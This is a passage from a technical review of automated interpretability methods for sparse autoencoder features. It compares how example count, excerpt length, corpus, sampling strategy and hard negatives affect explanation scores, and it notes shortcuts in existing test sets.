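$$\frac{p}{2}\left[(1-p)^{10} - (1-p)^{40}\right]$$

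For a meaning with a 5% share, this is 0.012, and the largest value for any share is about 0.017, at around 10%. One missing meaning per feature is therefore too little to explain the full gain of 0.03 that Paulo and colleagues found. Features may have several such meanings, or the extra examples may also help the explainer describe the main pattern. The measured gain is uncertain by almost 0.03 either way, so this comparison is only suggestive.

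Between 40 and 60 examples, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.002 for a 5% meaning, which is far too small to detect with 500 features. The levelling off in the table could therefore occur whether the explainer has reached its limit or uses every example perfectly. The last 20 examples can still help, because they reduce the chance of missing a 5% meaning from 13% to 5%, but this barely changes the detection score.

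Other experiments don't settle the question either. Puri and colleagues report better explanations with 50 examples than with 15, which is consistent with gains levelling off at around 40. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent-based explainer that starts with several candidate explanations for each feature. Its prediction accuracy was 0.648 with five candidates, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with 15. *SAGE* attributes the lower accuracy with five to features that need more than one interpretation, and the levelling off to candidates that repeat each other. This suggests that an explainer asked for a single answer may miss some of the patterns in its examples, though the gain from more candidates is small. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, an agent built to improve on Delphi's explanations scored 82%, about the same as Delphi's 84%.

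No published test appears to vary the number of examples with a 2026 explainer. To be informative, such a test would have to score rare meanings separately, because an overall detection score gives a 1% meaning a weight of at most 0.005. It would also have to check for overly broad explanations. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that the higher scores with more examples may reflect more general explanations rather than more accurate ones.

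### The length of each excerpt

Longer excerpts give the explainer more context, but also more irrelevant text. Paulo and colleagues compared three lengths.

| Score | 16 tokens | 32 tokens (default) | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (range misprinted) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.62–0.85) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.70 (0.57–0.81) |
| Embedding | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) | 0.65 (0.54–0.78) |

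Fuzzing and detection scores do not differ significantly between excerpts of 16 and 32 tokens, but the detection score falls by 0.04 at 64 tokens, which is about three standard errors. The embedding score also falls as the excerpts get longer. The paper nevertheless reports that excerpt length made no significant difference.

These losses may come from harder scoring rather than worse explanations. Paulo and colleagues say they changed the shown examples, but if the test excerpts also got longer, the scorer had to find the same few active tokens in more text. An embedding of a longer excerpt would also reflect more of the surrounding text and less of the words that activate the feature.

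The position of the active token matters as much as the length of the excerpt, because tokens after it cannot affect its activation. Paulo and colleagues allow the active token to appear anywhere in the excerpt. If all positions in a 32-token excerpt are equally likely, the explainer sees 15.5 preceding tokens on average, and fewer than eight in a quarter of cases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead uses the active token and up to 32 tokens before it, so everything in the excerpt could have influenced the activation.

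Some features depend on more text than either method provides. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe such features poorly and leave them to future work. They argue that longer excerpts would require fewer examples or a more powerful and expensive explainer.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs in which each feature has its own timescale, and uses contexts of 1,024 tokens to explain the features. The slow features follow a topic such as cosmology or population-based cancer research through a passage, while the fast ones respond to local wording. The representative excerpt for a slow feature is often a single clause from a much longer discussion. An explainer shown only such clauses might still recognise cosmology from the vocabulary, but it would have more trouble with a feature that depends on something mentioned once, a hundred tokens earlier.

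Short excerpts don't suit some other SAEs. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on the average activity over a whole turn of a conversation. Each feature has one value for the entire turn, so there is no active token around which to cut an excerpt. A language model judged that these features described the turn's overall character more completely than per-token features did.

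### The choice of corpus

Paulo and colleagues also replaced RedPajama-v2 with the Pile, another public text corpus, which they consider closer to the SAE's training data. The median detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.76 and the median embedding score from 0.67 to 0.69, but both gaps are within the noise. The lower quartile for detection rose from 0.63 to 0.67, which is harder to attribute to chance, so the Pile may help with the features that are hardest to explain. However, the test examples also come from the corpus, so the rise could be due to better explanations or easier tests.

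Paulo and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter much whether the corpus matches the SAE's training data. That conclusion is reasonable for the median score of the features they could test, though individual features' scores can change considerably between corpora. The corpus has a much larger effect on how many features researchers can test.

### Features that fire too rarely to explain

With the default settings, a feature needs 140 activating excerpts, 40 for the explainer and 100 for the scorer. A feature that fires on 200 tokens in the corpus may barely reach 140, because several of those tokens can fall in the same excerpt. Paulo and colleagues report how often features in Gemma 2 9B's SAEs activate no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens.

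| SAE size | Corpus | Tokens read at a time | At most 200 activations | No activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | Not reported | 5% |
| 131,000 features | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | About 10% | Not reported |

Many features that seem dead on RedPajama-v2 therefore fire on other text or with more context. The SAE's developers trained it on stretches of 1,024 tokens, and when Paulo and colleagues ran the language model on stretches of that length, the share of silent features fell from 15% to 5%. The length of text the language model reads affects whether a feature fires, and it is set separately from the length of the excerpts the explainer sees, which is 32 tokens.

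The size of the corpus also matters. EleutherAI recommends recording activations over at least 10 million tokens, but published experiments use from a few hundred thousand to more than a billion. The table shows how many activations to expect from a feature that fires on one token in 50,000 (200 activations in 10 million tokens) and from one that fires on one token in a million.

| Source | Tokens available for finding examples | Feature firing once in 50,000 tokens | Feature firing once in 1,000,000 tokens |
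|---|---|---|---|
| van der Ben and colleagues | 320,000 per corpus | 6 | 0.3 |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | About 500,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | About 2 million | 40 | 2 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 million | 200 | 10 |
| *SAE Interprets MoE* | 1.5 billion | 30,000 | 1,500 |

With a small corpus, requiring even ten activating excerpts per feature excludes many features. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 2,000 features from an SAE for Apertus-8B, an open language model, and found 264 that fired strongly enough to count as active on at least one of four corpora. Only 130 of these had ten activating excerpts. For Pythia-160M, they sampled 300 features, of which 258 were active and 143 had ten excerpts. They acknowledge that the choice of corpus introduces a small selection bias, because it determines which features they can score.

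Their counts also suggest that features specific to one domain tend to drop out under the ten-excerpt minimum, leaving mostly features that fire on all kinds of text. Of the 264 active Apertus features, 189 (72%) fired on all four corpora (the Pile, cleaned web text, Wikipedia and source code). Of the 130 with ten excerpts in at least one corpus, 128 (98%) had ten in every corpus. For Pythia, the share rose from 74% to 85%.

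The effect of this selection on the median score depends on how well the missing features would have scored, which nobody can measure without more examples. Under the deliberately harsh assumption that the 30% of features with at most 200 activations all scored 0.5, the median fuzzing score for the 131,000-feature SAE would fall from 0.76 to about 0.68. The 16,000-feature SAE loses only about 10% of its features on the same corpus, so comparing the two medians leaves out a larger share of the larger SAE's features.

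## Examples from the strongest activations or from the whole distribution

A researcher who has settled on 40 examples of 32 tokens must still decide which 40 of a feature's activating excerpts to show. Excerpts usually rank by the highest activation each one contains, and researchers choose from this ranking in three main ways:

- **Top sampling** takes the excerpts with the strongest activations.
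- **Random sampling** gives every activating excerpt the same chance, whatever its strength.
- **Quantile sampling** divides the ranking into bands with equal numbers of excerpts and takes the same number from each. With ten bands (deciles) and 40 examples, the explainer gets four examples per band.

### What the explainer can see under each method

A feature's strongest examples tend to resemble one another, so top sampling makes its main pattern easy to spot. But it omits the rest of the distribution, and how much it omits depends on the size of the corpus. If a feature fires on one token in 50,000, each time in a separate excerpt, the strongest 40 excerpts are the top fifth in a corpus of 10 million tokens, but only the top 0.13% in the 1.5 billion tokens used in *SAE Interprets MoE*. So two studies that both report top sampling can give their explainers very different samples of the same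 feature.

Random and quantile sampling both cover the whole distribution and produce the same mix of examples on average, but the mix varies more with random sampling. A random sample of 40 misses the strongest tenth only 1.5% of the time, but a sample of ten misses it 35% of the time. Quantile sampling with ten bands removes this risk, so it should help most in pipelines that show the explainer few examples. A weakness of both methods is that only about four of 40 examples come from the strongest tenth. If the pattern is hard to make out in the rest, the explainer may write a vague explanation that fits them all.

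### Scores under the three methods

Paulo and colleagues follow *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) in showing examples from different quantiles. They compared this approach with the alternatives on their test bed. The table gives medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

| Score | Random sampling | Quantile sampling | Top sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) |
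| Detection | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) |
| Embedding | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) |

Quantile sampling scores 0.04 higher than top sampling on fuzzing, which is the clearest result at about 3.5 standard errors. Both quartiles rise by a similar amount, so the gain isn't confined to features that are hard to explain. The gap on detection is 0.02, or about 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to rely on without paired differences. Random and quantile sampling score almost the same on both measures, as expected with 40 examples.

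The embedding score reverses the order. Top sampling comes first, 0.04 ahead of random sampling (about three standard errors), though its lead of 0.02 over quantile sampling could be chance. This is probably because strong examples lead the explainer to name a concrete subject, and an embedding model places text about that subject close to its name. Explanations that describe grammar score badly even when they are accurate. For example, Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on words such as "plus". Its explanation, about logical operators and conjunctions, has a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of only 0.43, because sentences containing "plus" can be about anything. The embedding score also agreed least with human raters, so the fuzzing result deserves more weight.

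### Accuracy at each level of activation

The medians hide a trade-off between accepting activating text and rejecting the rest. Because the activating test examples come equally from all ten deciles, Paulo and colleagues can calculate an explanation's accuracy at each level of strength. If $s_d$ is the share of activating excerpts that the scorer accepts in decile $d$, and $r$ is the share of non-activating excerpts that it rejects, then

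$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10} s_d + r\right)$$

Explanations from top sampling have a higher $r$, but their $s_d$ is lower outside the strongest deciles and falls steeply towards the weakest. Accuracy also declines towards weak activations with the other two methods, but by less. Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring only on the strongest activations would hide this difference.

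The formula gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. If averages behave like the medians, a detection score 0.02 lower means that the drop in the share of activating excerpts accepted is 0.04 larger than the rise in the share of non-activating excerpts rejected. For fuzzing, the gap between top and quantile sampling is 0.04, so the net loss is 0.08.

Balanced accuracy weights $r$ and average $s_d$ equally, which suits some uses of an explanation better than others. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the corpus, so nearly every excerpt in ordinary text could produce a false alarm. In a hypothetical example, a feature fires in one excerpt per thousand. The scorer accepts 60% of activating excerpts and rejects 90% of the others when given a broad explanation, compared with 50% and 95% when given a narrow one. The broad explanation has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.75 against 0.725, but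 the narrow one halves the false alarms and raises the share of accepted excerpts in which the feature really fires from 0.6% to 1.0%. Someone searching a corpus for the feature could therefore reasonably prefer the narrow explanation despite its lower score.

### The "buffer" feature and the "food" feature

Paulo and colleagues report two cases from the 42-layer model Gemma 2 9B where the sampling method made a large difference, but in opposite directions.

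| Feature | Shown examples | Explanation, abridged | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer", layer 8 | Top | A buffer that separates, shields or protects | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | Whole distribution | Separation in space or time, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| "Food", layer 32 | Top | Food or events involving food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| | Random | Words near prepositions, articles and terms for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

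For the buffer feature, the strongest examples share a meaning that the others lack, so the explanation written from them is narrow. Its detection score of 0.74 is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating excerpts the scorer accepted and the share of non-activating excerpts it rejected. The scorer therefore accepted 48% of activating excerpts if it rejected all the non-activating ones, and 58% if it rejected 90% of them. Assuming it rejected at least 90%, the explanation failed on between 42% and 52% of the excerpts in which the feature fires.

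The broader explanation is far more accurate, but it also seems to miss what the words share. "Buffer", "buffs" and "Buffy" have little in common except their first four letters, so the feature probably responds to the word piece "buff" in any sense. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a visual tool for finding faulty explanations, has a category called "missed syntax" for explanations that leave out a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word. An explanation that named the word piece would be shorter than either published one and would cover every sense.

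The food feature shows the opposite failure. With random examples, the explainer described the grammar around the active tokens, and its explanation scored barely better than a random one. The explanation from top examples scored 0.89 in detection. If the test examples came from all ten deciles, as they normally do in these experiments, the scorer correctly identified at least 78% of activating excerpts using that explanation. Most of the excerpts available to random sampling must therefore have fitted the food pattern, but the explainer missed it.

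The result in the food case therefore depends partly on the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. The default prompt lists the strength of every activation, so the model could have given more weight to the strong examples, but it apparently did not. A current explainer might recognise the subject from the same 40 excerpts, which would remove much of the reason for top sampling. The buffer case would not change in the same way, because no explainer can describe senses of a word that are missing from its examples.

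So top sampling suits a feature with one meaning that is obvious in the strong examples and subtle in the weak ones. Sampling from the whole distribution works better when a feature has several meanings or its strongest examples are a special case. Paulo and colleagues chose these two features to illustrate failures, so they are little evidence of how common each kind is. On balance, median fuzzing scores are better with sampling from the whole distribution.

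A researcher rarely knows in advance which kind of feature they are explaining. They can write an explanation from each sample and keep the one with the higher score, but this selection slightly inflates the score. With a standard error of 0.03 per score and independent errors, the better of two equally good explanations scores about 0.017 too high on average. Rescoring the chosen explanation on fresh excerpts removes this bias.

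### Whether weak activations are part of the meaning

Explanations written from only the strongest activations lose points because the test counts weak activations as much as strong ones. This is fair if the weak activations are part of what the feature responds to. If they are mostly noise, an explanation should not have to cover them, and the lower score is a fault of the test.

One argument that weak activations are noise comes from how an SAE works. It adds a learned bias to each feature's value and sets negative results to zero. The forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* notes that this bias is almost always negative, so a feature is active only on stronger examples of its direction, which "cuts out much of the noise". Some noise presumably still passes the threshold and appears as weak activations. But the SAE has already discarded the weakest responses,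 and training favoured keeping the rest, which is a reason to think the remaining weak activations are meaningful. The post adds that researchers should check whether neurons or random directions would do as well with the same kind of threshold.

Weak activations also contribute less to the reconstruction. The SAE multiplies each feature's direction by its activation, so an activation at a tenth of the maximum contributes a tenth as much. An explanation that omits weak activations therefore misses only a small contribution on each token, although the total may be large if weak activations are much more common than strong ones.

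Some researchers already treat weak activations as noise. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) drops activations below a threshold when it counts interpretable features, and describes the threshold as a trade-off between the number of features and their quality. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) is more cautious. It calls activation strength poorly understood and leaves it out of its default measurements, but reports that it is useful for deciding how to generate explanations.

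A narrow explanation would make weak activations look like noise, so more direct evidence requires a test that doesn't depend on an explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2026) devised one in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. A judge sees four excerpts from the same activation decile of a feature, plus one that doesn't activate it, and has to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The main experiments used SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the small model SmolLM2 135M.

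Human judges found the intruder 64% of the time over 105 features, and 78% of the time in the highest activation deciles. Llama 3.1 70B judged 1,800 features. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest activations than for the weakest, so part of the decline that Paulo and colleagues found comes from the features and not the explanations. Even in the weakest deciles, though, accuracy was well above chance, so weak activations are evidently not pure noise. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% in every decile, which makes their weak activations almost as recognisable as their strong ones. Accuracy for the other features dropped more sharply.

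Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that all five excerpts activated the feature, with one from a different decile than the other four. If a feature had a single meaning and was either on or off, its strong and weak examples would look alike and the judge could only guess. Over 3,700 features, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weakest example among four of the strongest 51% of the time, so most features don't fit that description. When it had to find one strong example among four weak ones, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing.

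This asymmetry makes sense if the strong examples are similar to each other and the weak ones are more varied. A weak example then stands out among strong ones, while a strong example among weak ones looks like the most typical member of the set, so the judge picks something else. That would also explain both published failures, because an explainer given only strong examples would write a narrow explanation, and one given mostly weak examples might find no pattern.

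How quickly accuracy falls towards weak activations also depends on whether the features come from an SAE or a transcoder, a similar network that predicts a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares the two using the same explainer, scorer and quantile sampling. Accuracy fell more slowly for transcoders, and the scorer made fewer false alarms. On Pythia-160M, with 32 features active at a time, the mean fuzzing score was 85.4% for a transcoder and 74.6% for an SAE. The researchers suggest that transcoder features probably keep a single meaning over more of their activation range. If weak activations were inherently noise, one would expect accuracy to fall similarly for both.

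The dispute therefore has no general answer, but the intruder test can help settle it for a particular feature. If judges cannot find the intruder among weakly activating excerpts, there may be nothing to explain, and top sampling loses little. If they can, an explanation that fails on those excerpts is incomplete. Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish "noisy activation", where a feature fires on examples with no coherent pattern, from cases where the explainer missed a real pattern. They compare three explainers' answers and three scores, and a person makes the judgement. In a case study with three experts, a classifier then extended such judgements to 16,384 features. Agreement between explainers is imperfect evidence because all of them could miss the same pattern, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases.

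### Combining strong and weak examples

If strong examples show the main pattern and weaker ones show its limits, including some of each is an obvious compromise. The table compares the examples that several recent pipelines select for a feature with many activating excerpts.

| Selection | Shown examples | From the strongest quarter | From the weakest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sampling | 40 | 40 | 0 |
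| Four from each decile (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose) | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten strongest and five from each quarter (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*) | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Five strongest and five random from the rest (*SAE Interprets MoE*) | 10 | About 6 | About 1 |

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes half of its examples from the strongest quarter of excerpts but still guarantees five weak ones. Five random examples guard less reliably against a narrow explanation, because 24% of draws include nothing from the weakest quarter. They would still expose a problem as large as the buffer feature's. If two-fifths of a feature's remaining excerpts have a second meaning, five random ones miss it only 8% of the time.

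*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) still uses pure top sampling. It ranks the examples stored on Neuronpedia by their maximum activation and keeps up to 12 distinct ones. Within each, it marks only the strongest token and any stretch of text that reaches at least 60% of that token's activation. It therefore leaves out examples that activate the feature only weakly, and leaves weaker activations unmarked in the examples it keeps.

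There appears to be no published comparison of a mixed selection with plain quantile sampling on the same features, so the case for mixing rests on the reasoning above. Its benefit may also depend on whether a description can contain more than one concept. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, criticise the assumption that each feature encodes one concept and propose descriptions that can contain several. An explainer that is given "buffer" and "Buffy" side by side could then list both instead of producing one phrase to cover them. This would not help with the food feature, where the explainer missed a single meaning.

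### Adding text on which the feature does not fire

All of these selections show the explainer only text where the feature fires. An explanation that is too broad can still fit every example, because the prompt includes no text where the feature is inactive.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures whether a feature also fires on newly generated text that resembles its activating examples. In one comparison, eight features scored above 0.9 on automated explanation but had a sensitivity of zero, meaning that they fired on none of the new text. For three of them, the cause may be that the generated passages began immediately with the text meant to activate the feature. The other five seem to depend on something that the generated text lacked. Similar text on which the feature does not fire might reveal what that is, but more activating examples would not necessarily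 do so.

How much the explainer can learn from non-activating text depends on how closely that text resembles the activating examples. If the vague explanation of the food feature fits half of all text, ten random excerpts would almost certainly show that it is too broad. The earlier example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" is much harder. If one excerpt in 500 contains "stop" in some other context, ten random excerpts have only a 2% chance of including one. To correct an explanation that mentions only "stop", the explainer needs to see non-activating excerpts that contain the word.

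In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) find such near misses by selecting non-activating sentences that are similar to activating ones. They argue that automated explanations tend to be too broad and to overlook multiple meanings. Near misses disprove these faulty explanations more effectively, so they are useful for revising a draft explanation as well as in the explainer's first prompt.

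For images, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) directly compares top examples alone with top examples plus the images that activate the feature least. GPT-5.6-Terra then predicts which of two new images activates the feature more, over 5,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and image model. The lowest-activation images are closer to random negatives than to near misses, so they should help more with vague explanations than with slightly broad ones. The text descriptions in the main comparison also come from top examples alone, so that comparison doesn't test how contrast affects written explanations.

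A fair test of near misses for text would keep the number of activating examples fixed. Paulo and colleagues' median fuzzing and detection scores were each 0.02 lower with 20 examples than with 40, so replacing 20 of 40 activating examples with near misses could hide an improvement of that size from the near misses.

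## Which examples the explanation is tested on

The choice of test excerpts can't change an explanation, but it can decide which of two explanations gets the higher score.

Suppose a feature has two candidate explanations. The narrow one fits the strongest activations almost perfectly but misses half of the weaker ones. The broad one fits activations of every strength equally well but also matches more text where the feature doesn't fire.

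| | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Activating excerpts accepted, strongest tenth | 95% | 80% |
| Activating excerpts accepted, each of the other nine tenths | 50% | 80% |
| Non-activating excerpts wrongly accepted | 2% | 15% |
| Balanced accuracy, testing only the strongest tenth | 0.965 | 0.825 |
| Balanced accuracy, testing all ten tenths equally | 0.76 | 0.825 |

If the test uses only the strongest tenth, the narrow explanation scores 0.14 higher than the other explanation. If it covers the whole distribution, the narrow explanation matches only 54.5% of activating excerpts and scores 0.06 lower. Both gaps are larger than the differences of 0.03 or 0.04 from changing the examples shown in the test bed.

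The test doesn't have to be extreme for the narrow explanation to win. If a share $w$ of the activating test excerpts comes from the strongest tenth and the rest from the other nine, its balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.50 + 0.45w + 0.98\right) = 0.74 + 0.225w$$

This passes 0.825 when $w$ is about 0.38, so a test set that takes 40% of its activating excerpts from the strongest tenth already favours the narrow explanation.

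The "buffer" feature is probably a real case of this kind. Its narrow explanation lost clearly on the whole distribution, but it described the strongest examples well and would have done much better on a test using only those.

### Tests made mostly of strong activations

Simulation scores usually come from a test set weighted heavily towards strong activations. Paulo and colleagues describe the standard set as a mix of the excerpts that activate a feature most and excerpts drawn at random from the corpus. They note that this introduces bias, which researchers accept to save money. Simulating hundreds of excerpts per feature would be expensive, and including the strongest activations makes a small sample less noisy.

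For SAE features, the random excerpts do little to correct the bias. Paulo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of contexts activate a given feature, so even a sample of 100 random excerpts would include an activating one at most about 1% of the time. In practice, the test compares a feature's strongest examples with text that doesn't activate it, and leaves out weaker activations.

Paulo and colleagues argue for treating an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier of whether a feature fires. Because a feature is nearly always at zero, one could capture most of its variance by predicting its average non-zero value wherever it should fire and zero everywhere else. Predicting whether it fires therefore matters more than predicting how strongly. Yes-or-no answers also take little compute, so the same amount of compute can cover test excerpts from every level of activation.

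Some newer evaluations still use very few activating excerpts. SAEBench, a public benchmark for comparing SAEs, tests explanations by detection on excerpts of 21 tokens. Chen rebuilt its test items for 50 features and found 200 activating excerpts, or four per feature. In 180 of them, the strongest token was exactly in the middle.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) use no separate test examples in *ScopeSAE*. They train an SAE on each token's activations from the layer that matters most to the model's next prediction, and compare its features with those of other SAEs. GPT-4o reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly and, in a single answer, describes the feature, classifies what triggers it and gives a score from 1 to 5. A 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions, a 3 means a clear pattern that quite a few examples don't fit, and a 1 means no pattern. Across 100 features per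 method, their SAE averaged 4.44, compared with 4.25 for the next best.

This score measures how much a feature's strongest examples resemble one another. GPT-4o doesn't have to predict anything from its description, and it sees no weaker examples or text where the feature is inactive. A description could therefore be much too narrow or much too broad without lowering the score, and the buffer feature could well get a 5. The 100 features also come only from those that exceed an activation of 15 and have at least four active contexts, so the average doesn't measure the rest of the SAE.

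Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores for 100 features with those of human annotators who followed the same instructions. The scores were identical for 91% of features and within one point for 98%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the scale as people do, but it doesn't validate the descriptions, because neither GPT-4o nor the annotators used them to predict activations.

### Random text and near misses

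Researchers use non-activating excerpts to catch explanations that are too broad. How well this works depends on the number of excerpts and, even more, on how researchers choose them. The last column of the table shows the chance that randomly drawn non-activating excerpts include at least one that the explanation wrongly matches, if it wrongly matches one excerpt in 500.

| Test set | Activating excerpts | Non-activating excerpts | Chance of including a 1-in-500 case |
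|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 18% |
| Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, on transcoders | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 50 | 50 random, plus up to 50 hard negatives | 10% from the random ones |
| Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small | 20 | 5 | 1% |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 2% |
| Zeng and colleagues | None | None | 0% |

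Suppose the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" does so in one excerpt in 5,000, while "stop" appears in other contexts in one excerpt in 500. An explanation that mentions only "stop" would then be wrong about ten of every eleven excerpts it matches. On a test with random non-activating text, it would wrongly accept only 0.2% of the non-activating excerpts, which would lower its expected balanced accuracy by just 0.001. An explanation that leaves out "won't" would lower expected balanced accuracy by 0.025 if those cases make up 5% of the feature's activations, even though the feature fires on every excerpt it matches.

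Adding random excerpts would not change this, because the expected loss depends on the rate of false matches, not the sample size. For a rare feature, that rate is low for almost any explanation that names the right word or topic. Researchers who tune a prompt on such a test will therefore tend to choose overly general explanations.

The remedy is to include near misses, also called hard negatives, among the non-activating test excerpts. In the invented case, suppose the broad explanation wrongly accepts 60% of hard negatives and the narrow one 10%. The narrow explanation then scores as high as the broad one once hard negatives make up about a third of the non-activating excerpts, even when the activating excerpts cover the whole distribution. If all the non-activating excerpts are hard negatives, the narrow explanation scores 0.72 and the broad one 0.60.

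*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures the effect on real features. Its hard negatives are excerpts in which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction fires. The study uses Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B in turn as explainer and scorer, and reports the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. For 100 random features from standard SAEs on each of eight language models, the average with Qwen as explainer falls from 0.79 against random text to 0.68 against hard negatives, a loss of nearly two-fifths of the margin over chance. With Mistral as explainer, it falls from 0.76 to 0.68.

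Hard negatives also affect a comparison between SAEs. The study finds that one direction dominates the activations of many language models, and it proposes "bypass" SAEs, which are trained after that direction is removed. To test whether bypass SAEs make important features easier to explain, the study scores explanations of the 100 features in each SAE whose removal harms the language model most. The table gives results for five of the models with Mistral as explainer.

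| Language model | Random text, standard SAE | Random text, bypass SAE | Hard negatives, standard SAE | Hard negatives, bypass SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.665 | 0.715 | 0.629 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.669 | 0.743 | 0.554 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.645 | 0.737 | 0.594 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.586 | 0.699 | 0.625 | 0.621 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.831 | 0.733 | 0.779 | 0.581 |

On Qwen-2.5-7B, bypass improves the score by 0.113 against random text (95% interval 0.064 to 0.158), but the gain disappears against hard negatives. On Pythia-1.4B the gain is the same with both kinds of negative, and on Llama-3.1-8B the loss from bypass doubles with hard negatives. The paper gives intervals only for random text, so the standard SAE's slight leads against hard negatives on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B are best treated as ties. With Qwen as explainer, bypass still scores well above the standard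 SAE against hard negatives on all three Pythia models, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B. Bypass therefore helps on these models in at least one pairing of explainer and scorer, but the size of the benefit depends on the negatives.

A reasonable explanation can still score low against hard negatives, because SAEs are prone to "feature absorption", in which a general feature doesn't fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra if the SAE has a separate feature for it. The two features could easily have similar directions, which would make text about algebra a hard negative for the mathematics feature. The explanation "mathematics" would then lose points, even though it describes the feature as well as any short phrase could. An accurate explanation would have to add "except algebra", which describes a quirk of the SAE.

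Selecting negatives by similar direction also doesn't guarantee a harder test. For the standard SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B, the scorer did slightly better against the hard negatives than against random text. Reporting the two scores separately, as this study does, is useful because a single average would hide both effects.

### Test sets that give away the answer

A good score is evidence for an explanation only if the scorer needs the explanation to get it. Some fuzzing items fail this condition, because the scorer can answer them with the rule described earlier, which checks only whether the middle token is marked. Chen looked for similar rules in other pipelines and found that fixing one cue often leaves another. The table gives balanced accuracy for fuzzing and correlation for simulation.

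| Test items | Rule that ignores the explanation | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Accept unless the number of marks is the one used for non-activating items | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, newer runs on Gemma 2 2B | The same | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Fuzzing items from current Delphi code | Accept unless one particular position has a mark | 0.978 | Not measured |
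| OpenAI simulation, 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Predict activity throughout the first five sequences listed | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The number of marks reveals the answer because Neuronpedia's software uses different rules for the two kinds of excerpt. In an activating excerpt, it marks only tokens that reach 30% of the maximum activation. In a non-activating excerpt, it marks as many tokens as are active at any strength in an average activating excerpt. On GPT-2 small, activating excerpts therefore average 1.9 marks and non-activating ones average 3.6. The newer Gemma runs no longer place the strongest token in the middle, but the number of marks still differs. These rules don't affect detection items, which have no marks.

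The OpenAI result concerns neurons, not SAE features, and the cue is the order of the sequences. For each neuron, OpenAI's public data list the five most strongly activating sequences first. On 287 of the 400 neurons, predicting 1 for every token in those five sequences and 0 elsewhere gives a higher correlation than GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it can't have used the shortcut. The result shows how much knowing which sequences are active can raise the simulation score, even without knowing which tokens are active.

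Chen separates the two kinds of knowledge with an identity. If $r_w$ is the correlation between predicted and true activations within sequences, and $r_b$ the correlation between the sequences' averages, then

$$r = \eta\hat\eta\, r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between sequences, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. A prediction that is constant within each sequence has no within-sequence term and can score at most $\eta$, which averages 0.288 on OpenAI's data. GPT-4's average $r_w$ is 0.143, so its predictions contain information about individual tokens that the order rule lacks, even though the rule scores higher overall.

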